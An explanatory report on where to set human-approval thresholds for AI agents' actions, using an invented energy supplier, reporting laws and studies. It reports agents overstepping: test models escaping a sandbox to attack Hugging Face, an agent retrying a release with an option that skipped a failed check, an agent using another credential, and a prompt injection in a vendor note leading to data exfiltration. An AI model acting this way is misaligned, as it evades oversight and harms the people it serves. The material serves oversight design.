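A payment company could work out its threshold under DORA with less guesswork. If 400,000 clients use a service, the company reaches the 10% limit at 40,000 clients, before it reaches the limit of 100,000. Suppose an agent's error damages clients' account data, the error counts as an incident under DORA, and correcting each account costs €2.50 in overtime and compensation. The €100,000 cost limit then also falls at 40,000 clients. An error that affects 40,001 clients exceeds both limits, and the company must report it if the service is critical. If that error lasts more than a day, it also exceeds the duration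 limit, which can take the place of the cost limit.

The reporting deadline belongs in the inventory too. If a clerk at the supplier discovers the misdirected letters at 5 p.m. on Friday, the 72 hours end at 5 p.m. on Monday, so someone has to be able to assess the breach over the weekend. Finding the letters sooner might avoid the report altogether. If they are still in the post room, staff can pull them out before any stranger reads one. Reversibility therefore has some influence on whether the supplier must report under Article 33, because undoing the error quickly enough can remove the risk.

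### Reportable mistakes that staff can undo

That connection is loose, though, and an error at Citigroup shows how little an error's size has to do with how easily it can be undone. In April 2024 the bank credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. According to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), an employee had to type the payment into a rarely used backup screen. The amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee didn't delete. A second official assigned to check the payment also missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and the bank reversed it several hours later.

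No money left the bank in the error described in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). A spokesperson said the error was between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. Citigroup still told the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency about it, according to a person with knowledge of the matter.

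Citigroup seems to have told its regulators about this easily reversed entry without being obliged to. According to The Irish Times, banks don't have to report near misses, meaning errors in which they get the money back. But Citigroup was trying to convince regulators at the time that it had fixed long-standing problems, which gave it a reason to be open. A policy of holding only what the bank must report might therefore have let the entry through. Holding anything the bank would report, even voluntarily, might have caught it, so the policy has to state which rule applies.

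Four years earlier, Citigroup had sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon instead of the intended $7.8 million interest payment. Lake reports that a two-year legal battle followed. The $81 trillion entry was 90,000 times as large but took only hours to undo, because the bank still controlled both accounts. The cooperation test would have distinguished these cases in advance.

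The exemption for near misses is also hard to apply in advance, because whether a bank has to report a mistaken payment can depend on whether it recovers the money, and nobody knows that when the software is about to pay. Whoever sets the threshold has to assume that recovery will fail unless a trial has shown otherwise.

DORA provides a clearer example of a reversible event that a firm must report. Suppose a bank's payment service stops for three hours and affects a fifth of its clients. Staff restart it, every delayed payment goes through, and nobody loses money. The outage still exceeds DORA's thresholds for clients affected and downtime, so the bank must report it to its regulator if the service is critical. SB 53 goes further, because its rule on deceptive models can require a report even when nobody has been harmed.

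Reporting duties are mostly about severity, which is sometimes useful, as with the wrong note about a home ventilator. Article 33 covers accidental changes to personal data, and an error that could leave someone without power for a ventilator plainly puts that person at risk. A mistake by an agent that had permission to edit the record may or may not be a breach of *security*, but the supplier doesn't need to settle that to set a threshold. If its lawyers can't rule out a duty to report, that is reason enough to hold the action.

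### Lasting harm that nobody has to report

Suppose the supplier's agent writes to a customer who died last month and threatens to cut off his electricity, and his widow reads the letter. The supplier can apologise, cancel the debt and correct the account within the hour, but it can't undo her distress. None of the four duties seems to cover this, and it is hard to think of another law that would require a report. The GDPR doesn't protect information about dead people, the supplier's computers worked normally, and distress of this kind falls short of serious harm to health. If reporting were the supplier's only test, the agent could go on sending such letters without approval.

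SB 53 has a reporting category for the theft of a frontier model's weights, but it covers only thefts that lead to death or bodily injury. A developer can't recall stolen weights that somebody may already have copied, so a theft could cause a permanent loss and need no report under that category. Other laws, such as those on what companies must tell investors, might still require one. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a different definition, which includes thefts that cause only property damage.

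A state's government may also take an event seriously even though it falls below the state's reporting threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack, accusing it of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Whatever the court decides, the case is a reason not to assume that a decision is safe to automate just because its consequences wouldn't have to be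 reported.

Legislators may have good reasons to set the reporting threshold high, such as limits on how many reports an authority can read and how much paperwork small firms can handle. These reasons have nothing to do with whether a particular mistake can be put right. Suppose the supplier sends one customer's payment history to a stranger and decides that this creates a risk, but not a high one. Today the supplier must report the mistake. Under the proposed change to the GDPR, it would no longer have to do so for Irish customers, but the UK rule would still require a report for British ones, even though the letter would be equally hard to take back in both countries.

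If a plausible error would have to be reported, the supplier has a good reason to hold the action for approval. But an error that doesn't have to be reported may still be hard to undo, so the absence of a reporting duty is very weak evidence that the action can proceed without approval.

### The case for a line drawn elsewhere

Despite these mismatches, the main reason to use the test instead of measuring reversibility directly is that the people who want the agent to work faster can't change the threshold by themselves. A manager at the invented supplier could raise the staff-hours limit from 16 to 20 in an afternoon, and might do so because approvals were piling up. Raising the threshold in Article 33 would require the agreement of the EU's member states and Parliament. A proposal to raise it was public by November 2025, and a year later Parliament still hadn't agreed its position.

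In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI could adopt such monitoring itself at any time, but even a large company has to ask for a change in the law. Not everyone thinks the present reporting threshold is in the right place. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

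An auditor can also compare the supplier's classification with the text of Article 33 and what the authority has published about it, but can check a 16-hour limit only against the supplier's own reasoning. The supplier must be ready to recognise reportable breaches anyway, so some of the work needed to apply this threshold is already required.

This argument is stronger for some duties than for others. DORA's limit of 100,000 clients leaves little to interpret once a firm has counted those affected. Article 33 of the GDPR sets the wording, but the organisation itself makes the first judgement about what is "unlikely to result in a risk", so someone who can't change the threshold can still argue that a particular letter falls below it.

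If the law became looser, a policy that refers only to "reportable breaches" would give the agent more freedom as soon as the amendment took effect, without anyone at the supplier deciding to. It would be safer for the supplier to write "reportable under Article 33 as it stood on 1 December 2026" and decide at a scheduled review whether to adopt the new threshold.

### Classifying events to avoid a report

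Tying approval to reporting gives staff a new reason to describe errors as minor. If the billing team writes "misdirected letters are unlikely to put customers at risk" in the inventory, its agent can send letters without waiting for approval. When letters do go astray, someone will have less than three days to decide whether to report it. They will find a document from their own company stating that no report is needed, which could distort how the company applies the law.

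A lawyer may instead want the entries kept vague, because a written statement that an error is reportable would embarrass the company if the error happened and went unreported. But engineers couldn't build a gate from vague entries.

Numerical limits also give firms an incentive to split incidents. A payment company could stay below a limit of 40,000 clients by treating one faulty update as two incidents of 25,000. DORA partly addresses this by counting incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the criteria. It also limits the benefit of delaying classification. A firm must give notice within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and in any case within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

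The GDPR also makes quiet classification harder by requiring organisations to keep a record of every personal data breach, including those they don't report. The record must cover each breach's effects and what the organisation did about it, and the authority can ask to see it. The invented supplier could use the same record to check its threshold. An inventory entry would be wrong if, for example, it listed misdirected account letters as harmless but the breach record showed that two of the last 30 had led to attempted fraud.

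The supplier should also separate the two decisions. Its data protection officer, who isn't responsible for how many letters the agent sends, could decide which errors are plausibly reportable. The inventory could use the label "may be reportable: hold" but never "not reportable", so that the decision about reporting waits until staff know what has happened. If the billing team disagrees with a hold, it can submit a written request for a change, with an example of the letter and the name of the person who would have to explain it to the regulator.

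## Combining the tests and deciding what happens above the line

The three tests often give different results for the same action. If the invented supplier's agent pays a bank refund of £410 instead of £140, staff need about an hour to deal with it, far below the 16-hour limit, and the supplier probably doesn't have to report it. But only the customer can return the extra £270. The supplier needs a rule for such cases. It also has to decide what happens to actions that cross the line, because human approval is only one option.

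### Any one test, a score or grades

The simplest rule is to hold an action if any one test flags it. The reason for each hold then fits in a sentence, such as "the customer would have to send the money back", which a clerk can understand and an auditor can check. A second test may also flag an action that the first missed because of a mistake. For example, if somebody underestimates the hours needed to correct a letter, the outside-party test may still flag the letter.

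The drawback is that the rule can hold many actions. Suppose the staff-hours test flags 2% of the supplier's actions, the reporting test 5% and the outside-party test 10%. The rule holds 10% of actions if the outside-party test also flags everything the other two flag, and 17% if no two tests flag the same action.

A weighted score adds the results together instead. Suppose the supplier gives the staff-hours test a weight of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, and holds anything that scores 0.5 or more. An action earns the staff-hours weight in proportion to how much of the 16 hours it would use, up to the full 0.4. The wrong refund scores

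0.4 × 1/16 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.325

so the agent pays it without asking anyone. The letter that threatens to disconnect a man who died last month gets the same score if the apology and correction take an hour. In both cases, good results on two tests hide the fact that the supplier can't undo the effect. Saving staff time doesn't make a customer any more likely to return money.

With these weights, failing one test is never enough to hold an action, so even a 100-hour clean-up would pass if it involved no outsider and no regulator. The supplier could lower the line to 0.3, but then failing any one test would be enough, as under the any-one rule, and the score would add needless arithmetic. The change would also unintentionally lower the staff-hours limit from 16 hours to 12.

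A score can take account of near misses, which have no effect under the any-one rule. For example, an error at a payment company might take 15 staff-hours to reverse and affect 9% of clients, just under both the staff-hours limit and DORA's 10% limit. A score could also be used to sort the approval queue, where poorly chosen weights only change which case a clerk reads first.

Under graded classes, such as Waghmare and Sufi's R0 to R4, the worst effect decides the class, so a good result on one test can't offset a bad one on another. Grades let the supplier treat a refund that needs a customer's cooperation differently from a disclosure that nobody can remedy, but they also create more boundaries to disagree about. A reasonable compromise is to use the any-one rule to decide whether an action crosses the line and to grade only the actions above it, where the grade helps to choose the response.

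### Why the least reversible step decides

An agent often takes several actions to finish one job. To close a dormant account, the supplier's agent might draft a final bill, pay the remaining credit into the customer's bank account and mark the account as closed. Staff can restore the draft and reopen the account, but they can't take back the payment. The whole job is only as reversible as the payment, so an inventory entry that reads "closes account: restorable" would be wrong.

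Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, apply this principle in a program that checks an agent's proposed actions against a hand-written list of which actions undo which. Each step gets a score, φ, between 0 and 1. An exactly reversible step scores whatever confidence the list's author has in that entry. A compensable step scores the same confidence reduced by the expected loss, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence takes the lowest score of any step:

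φ(sequence) = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

If nine steps score 1 and the tenth scores 0, their average is 0.9, which would pass POLAR's threshold of 0.80. But POLAR uses the minimum score, which is 0, so it blocks the sequence.

The minimum misses small losses that add up, because a hundred steps with a small loss each score the same as one. The supplier still needs its running total of staff-hours to catch them. POLAR's scores also combine the author's certainty with the effort a reversal takes. A score of 0.75 could mean that the author was unsure an effortless reversal would work or certain that a laborious one would, and the supplier would want to know which.

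A sequence can also be worse than any of its steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted and the file name is unremarkable, so that step looks acceptable when checked alone. A sequence should therefore get at least the class of its least reversible step, and a higher one if the steps together disclose or destroy something that no single step would.

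Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked what it detected, one agent's rate of completed unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

The supplier should put its gate right before the first step that crosses the line, and move the steps that staff can undo ahead of it. If the agent drafts the final bill and suspends the account before it asks for approval to pay, a clerk who refuses can still undo both steps. Some systems ask a person to approve the whole plan once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a way to reduce fatigue. This is sensible if the system asks again whenever the amount or recipient differs from the plan.

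### Five responses

An approval gate suits an action that can wait and that a person can judge by looking at the case. A clerk can compare a refund with the customer's ledger in a minute or two. For a letter, the gate also has to show her when the address last changed and who changed it, because she can't tell from the letter alone that the address belongs to an abusive former partner. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises giving reviewers the data behind a proposed action and its possible consequences. If nobody answers in time, AWS typically recommends blocking the action.

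Blocking isn't always safe, though. If the supplier's agent wants to record that a household has *started* using a home ventilator, an unanswered request could leave that household off the network company's list all weekend. Each entry should specify what happens when nobody answers.

Delayed execution works when someone or something will find a mistake during the delay. The supplier could hold each day's refunds overnight and compare them with what it owes before sending them to the bank.

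Sometimes each action is below the line and only their total crosses it, as with draft bills. Smaller batches help in that case if a failed check stops the next batch, but they don't make a letter that is dangerous on its own any safer.

If the system confirms a saved copy before the action runs, the action can move below the line and run without waiting for approval. But saved copies may remove fewer approval requests than an organisation hopes. In the agent runs that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private saved copy. Treating those 15 as restorable removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs. The other 14 were in runs where the experimenters had planted an attack. A company would probably gain more if its agent mainly edits internal records than if it mainly sends payments and messages.

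Prohibition is best for actions the agent doesn't need to take, such as exporting the supplier's customer list. It also fits cases where one mistake would be intolerable and reviewers would often miss it. The organisation can still have a person do the work.

Tests by Kang and colleagues suggest that refusing every action that is hard to undo can stop an agent from doing things customers have asked for. They had POLAR refuse every action below its threshold, and tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weakest models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. On the retail tasks, the score of a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks but not harm prevented, so they can't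 show whether the refusals were worth it.

### Why instructions are not enough

The supplier could tell its agent, "Ask before paying any refund above £50." This would be quick to set up, but it would depend on the model interpreting and following the instruction correctly every time.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents stay within their instructions, deliberately leaving out access controls that would have blocked unauthorised actions. The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised, and developed 286 tasks from them. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a software error and consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply containing the user's sensitive code. The researchers ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs,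 for 6,864 runs.

The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a supplier that only guards against attackers would miss much of the problem.

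The tasks behind the 19.2% came from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday work. It also doesn't measure how often agents break explicit prohibitions. In the forum task, the limit follows from what the user didn't authorise, whereas the supplier's £50 rule would be much clearer. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run a comparison with access controls switched on. But an agent whose login can't pay £410 won't pay it, however it interprets its instructions, unless it finds another credential with the necessary permission, as PocketOS's agent did.

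Instructions are still worth writing. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, since a more careful model may both ask more and overstep less.

The agent must also be unable to switch the limit off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent's software release failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The supplier's payment system should therefore refuse any refund above £50 from the agent unless a clerk approves it, and the agent's login should not be able to grant that approval.

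Some organisations may want a second AI model to act as the gate. Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent, for users who don't want to approve each action. The gate blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic says this gate shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision about risk, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a model that reads the same text. A fixed rule can easily enforce a £50 limit but is much worse at detecting a cruel sentence in a letter, so a model could help with that as an additional check.

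### How the definition sets the workload

The share of actions that cross the line depends heavily on where an organisation draws it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email) made through its public interface for developers. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, a gate on R2 to R4 would have stopped 1,904 of the 8,761 calls in ordinary runs, or about 22%.

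If the invented supplier's agent took 1,000 actions a day, the lower rate would produce 8 approval requests and the higher one 217. At six minutes each, the requests would take 48 minutes of work a day at the lower rate and nearly 22 hours at the higher one.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counted only calls that Claude considered irreversible, while the gate also stopped compensable and hard-to-recover actions. Nearly half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, and its sample gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits. The replay used recordings of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing tasks from two benchmarks. Waghmare and Sufi themselves assigned classes to the benchmark tools, whereas Claude inferred reversibility from the context of each call. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy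 reasons, and it couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated.

The replay does allow a fair comparison of the gates, because Waghmare and Sufi applied all of them to the same calls. The last column covers the 29 of the 47 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action.

| What the gate stops | Ordinary calls stopped | Share of ordinary calls | Attack actions stopped |
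|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions | 1,087 | 12.4% | 9 of 29 |
| Any action that changes something | 1,895 | 21.6% | 18 of 29 |
| R2 to R4, with web requests as possible leaks | 1,904 | 21.7% | 29 of 29 |
| R2 to R4, with web requests as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 21.6% | 18 of 29 |

The reversibility classes saved almost no work compared with stopping every change. An organisation that adopts them will probably not reduce approvals by much unless it also makes more of its actions restorable.

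The better attack coverage depends entirely on how the stricter gate treats web requests. An attacker can trick an agent into requesting a web address that contains stolen data, so an action that looks like reading can send data out. Once the agent had read any data, the stricter gate treated later web requests as disclosures unless the organisation had approved the destination. A supplier whose agent has no web access has no reason to expect this improvement.

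"Stopped" here means that the system would have asked a person, who might have said yes.

### What people do with approval requests

Hossain and colleagues tested how reviewers handle such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and asked each to approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
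|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging that information is uncertain, since the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

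These results also affect the staff-hours limit. In the break-even formula, *q* is the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong action, and the study's figures imply a *q* of 45% with the short description and about 76% with the best screen. If 1% of actions are wrong and a review takes six minutes, the limit falls from about 22 hours to 13, because better reviews are worth using more often. The supplier shouldn't use these values of *q* directly, though, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one bad refund in a hundred may well be less alert.

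Frequent approval requests can also wear people down, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its requests. That could mean users are careless or that most of the requests were fine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives more direct evidence from 290 user reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, which the paper attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that didn't explain what the command would do played a part in 31 reports, including some of the same 80.

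In theory, sending a reviewer too many requests can let more dangerous actions through than sending fewer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent the reviewer every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. The simulation involved no people, and its result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't establish how many requests are too many.

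The best data on real behaviour come from Anthropic's autonomy study, though people disagree about how to interpret them. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users.

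Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check every step, but as people gain experience they shift to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats this interpretation but also treats approval fatigue as a serious weakness.

The pessimistic interpretation is that people get tired of prompts and turn them off, and that a few more interruptions don't make up for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's case somewhat, because they show that more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck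 or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

The data can't settle the question. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from people changing a setting to suit their preferences. Someone who approves each step also has less reason to interrupt. Even if Anthropic's interpretation is right, it offers little reassurance about actions above the line. Watching and stepping in works for code that a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but not for a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS or an instant bank payment.

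One experiment casts doubt on written thresholds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by a model. Participants had also explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. The invented supplier's rules might work better than rules written for an experiment because they would draw on a tested inventory, but the study gives no evidence that they would.

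Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. A system shouldn't stop requiring approval for refunds because a clerk has approved 50 in a row. AWS allows standing approvals for routine work but limits each one to a specific command, type of detail or resource, and requires that it be revocable. At the supplier, "credits of up to £20 to energy accounts" might qualify, but "refunds" would be too broad.

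*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction and flagging low-quality approvals. The supplier could try these, but reducing unnecessary requests seems a better place to start.

### The five actions of the invented supplier

The table below applies the tests to the energy supplier's agent. Any one test is enough to put an action over the line. The outside-party column uses the cooperation test, so it also flags effects that nobody can correct. All the figures are invented. "Not flagged" means only that nobody has identified a plausible error that the supplier would have to report.

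Suppose the supplier has also fixed the fault it found in its account-closure trial. A closed account now keeps its direct debit and payment history for 30 days, and the customer gets an email explaining how to stop the closure. After 30 days, a timer cancels the direct debit and erases the history.

| Action | Staff-hours to reverse one | Needs an outsider, or can't be corrected? | May be reportable? | What happens |
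|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an ordinary account note | 0.1 | No | Not flagged | Agent acts |
| Changes a note about medical equipment | 0.3 | Yes, once the network company has the change | Yes | Clerk approves before the nightly list goes out |
| Corrects a bill, still in draft | 0.1 | No | Not flagged | Agent acts, up to five an hour |
| Posts a bill with a higher amount | 1 | Yes, the customer could miss a rent payment | Not flagged | One-day delay with a check; clerk approves increases above £50 |
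| Credits a refund to an energy account | 0.2 | No | Not flagged | Agent acts |
| Pays a refund to a bank account | 1 | Yes, the customer must return it | Not flagged | Overnight delay with a check; clerk approves amounts above £50 |
| Sends an insulation leaflet | 0.1 | No | Not flagged | Agent acts |
| Sends an ordinary account letter | 0.2 | Yes, a stranger can't unread it | Yes, if enough go astray | Pause after 500 for a sample check |
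| Sends a letter about health, debt, bank details or a new address | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Clerk approves each letter |
| Closes a dormant account, up to day 30 | 0.3 | No | Not flagged | Agent acts, up to 40 unchecked closures |
| The same closure, after day 30 | 3 | Yes, the customer must set up a new direct debit | Yes, the timer has erased personal data | Clerk approves before the timer runs |

No single action comes near the 16-hour limit. A supplier that applied only that test, one action at a time, would let the agent do everything in the table. The test matters only for running totals. If the supplier again sets aside 4 of the 16 hours for finding a fault, it can reopen 40 accounts in the other 12, at 0.3 hours each. After day 30, it could reopen only four in the same 12 hours.

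The account closure crosses the line on day 30 without further action by the agent. The supplier should therefore require a clerk's approval when the timer expires, rather than when the agent issues the original command. By day 30, the clerk can see whether the customer has replied and whether the meter is still recording usage. On day 1, a mistake would be easy to reverse but there would be little evidence of one, and an approval given then would not require anyone to check again on day 30. If nobody approves the closure in time, the account should stay suspended, with the direct debit and payment history intact.

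## Recording the thresholds and reviewing them

A threshold record states how the organisation has classed one type of action, the evidence for that classification, who decided it and when the decision expires. It adds test results, names and dates to the inventory entry. At the hypothetical supplier, the clerk who approves account closures on day 30 and the engineer who builds the timer both need to know why the supplier chose that day, and they can find the reason in the record.

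*Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use*, published by the law firm Wiley on Wiley Connect, recommends writing down an agent's goals, tools, data sources, prohibited actions and approval points before deployment, and making one person inside the company accountable for the agent. Besides this record of the whole agent, the supplier needs one for each type of action, because the same agent both sends harmless leaflets and pays out money.

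### A record for refunds

Here is the supplier's record for refunds to bank accounts. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action and arguments | Pays a customer's credit balance to a bank account (customer, amount, account number) |
| Affected data | Bank details, ledger balance, payment history |
| Undo route, and who may use it | Before release to the bank, any billing clerk can cancel the payment. After release, the supplier can only ask the customer to return it |
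| Undo window | Until 7 a.m. on the next working day; after that, none the supplier controls |
| Staff-hours to reverse | 0.1 before release, timed on 3 November 2026; 1 after release, estimated on the same day |
| Outside parties | The customer and the customer's bank |
| Reporting duty | Not flagged; the data protection officer assesses any payment to the wrong account |
| Resulting class | Above the line under the outside-party test; irreversible after release |
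| What the gate does | Holds every refund overnight for a check against the ledger. A clerk approves any refund above £50, and every refund once the day's unapproved total reaches £2,000 |
| If nobody answers | The refund stays unpaid and the duty manager gets an alert after one working day |
| Owner | Billing manager |
| Approver | Finance risk manager |
| Expiry date | 3 May 2027 |

The staff-hours figure for cancellation comes from timing the work, but the figure for work after release is only an estimate, because a full trial would need a real customer to send money back. The daily total covers a fault that overpays a thousand customers by £50 each, which would cost £50,000 without any single refund exceeding the limit.

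Waghmare and Sufi advise recording what the action affects, who has the authority to reverse it, what information has been saved, how the recovery works and under what conditions. They want recovery claims that a test could prove wrong. For example, "any billing clerk can cancel until 7 a.m." is testable, unlike "refunds are low risk." A test at 6:45 would disprove it if the only clerk on shift had no access to the payment system.

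The supplier should name a person and a deputy beside each job title. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and shows what they may decide, what triggers their intervention and where they escalate a problem.

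### One record for policy and software

Suppose the supplier's written policy says that a clerk must approve refunds above £50, and an engineer types the same limit into the payment system. During a backlog, somebody raises the setting to £500 and forgets to change it back. An auditor who reads only the policy won't discover the change. If the payment system takes its limit directly from the threshold record, nobody has to keep a separate setting in line with the policy.

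Waghmare and Sufi built their classification software this way. It looks up each proposed action in a machine-readable record and applies the first rule that matches. In 738 checks of these rules, the software returned the expected class every time. Because they derived the expected answers from the same rules, the checks show that the software followed its records, but not that the records were right. The supplier would have the same problem. If somebody enters £500 in the record by mistake, the policy and the gate will match, but both will be wrong.

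IMDA describes a related approach at Ant International, a payments company that is trying out a tool for building agent workflows. Staff describe a workflow in plain language and confirm it before the tool converts it into code. People who understand the work can then correct the description, though the conversion could still introduce errors. The supplier should therefore test the working gate as well as read the record. Each night, a script could submit refunds of £50.00 and £50.01 to a dummy account and check that only the second waits for a clerk.

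The agent's login must not be able to edit the records. The gate also needs a rule for actions whose record is missing or has expired. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if no approval policy covers it or its human supervisors can't be reached. This default suits most of the supplier's actions, but if the gate holds a note about a new ventilator, it should also alert a person.

Each entry in the gate's log should include the version of the record that applied and what the gate did, because the action's class alone may not show what happened. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's gate leaves decisions about actions in the two lowest classes to the organisation's other permissions, so an R0 action could still have waited for approval.

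### Who may change a class

Any clerk who discovers that an action is harder to undo than recorded should be able to raise its class at once. If the clerk is wrong, the supplier loses a few minutes per refund until somebody corrects the record. If the class is too low and the clerk has to wait for a committee to raise it, the agent could pay out money that the supplier never gets back. Because raising a class makes some customers wait longer for their refunds, the approver should confirm or reverse the change within, say, five working days. The stricter class applies in the meantime.

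Lowering a class should take longer and require evidence. A useful precedent is the Canadian federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that gives each automated decision system one of four impact levels. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department can't lower a system's level by adding safeguards. The level changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information about the project.

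A similar rule would suit reversibility, except that only measures that change what staff can undo would justify a lower class. A clerk's check or a more accurate model makes a wrong refund less likely but no easier to recover, so neither is a reason to lower the class. A saved copy or a longer delay before payment can be, once a trial has confirmed that it works. Waghmare and Sufi also require the organisation to document its reason, and they rule out lowering the class of a disclosure.

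The person who accepts the evidence should come from outside the team that benefits. At the supplier, the finance risk manager decides, because the billing team gets through its work faster when refunds don't wait. Canada also requires an outside check for projects at impact level 2 or above, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A small company without a risk manager could ask its data protection officer or an outside accountant. Whoever decides must be able to refuse without consequences, which is unlikely if the billing manager writes their appraisal.

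IMDA describes a similar division of work at PwC Singapore for an agent that drafts reports. One person remains accountable for how staff use the agent, a technology risk team advises on controls, and developers rather than users put changes to the model through the company's standard change process.

These rules mainly guard against gradual change. The law firm Bristows argues that most organisations will never decide to run an agent beyond their controls, but will end up doing so as they add a tool or find that an approval gate slows them down. It wants every increase in an agent's autonomy to be a decision that someone senior owns. At the supplier, that decision is visible because the owner has to sign a request to lower a class and the approver has to answer it.

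### Exceptions that end by themselves

Sometimes the supplier will have a good reason to depart briefly from a recorded threshold. Suppose a pricing error leaves 400 customers owed £80 each. At six minutes per approval, clerks would need 40 hours to approve these identical refunds. The billing manager could ask for an exception that lets the agent pay exactly £80, once, to each customer on a checked list, until Friday at 5 p.m. The most the agent could pay out under this exception is £32,000. Raising the limit from £50 to £100 for a month would also release every unrelated refund in that range.

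The exception log should record the reason for the exception, who requested it, who approved it, its limits and its end time. The gate should read the end time and return to the normal rule automatically. If the billing manager wants to renew the exception more than once, she should apply to change the record itself, with the required evidence, because a limit that the supplier suspends in eight months out of twelve is no longer its real limit.

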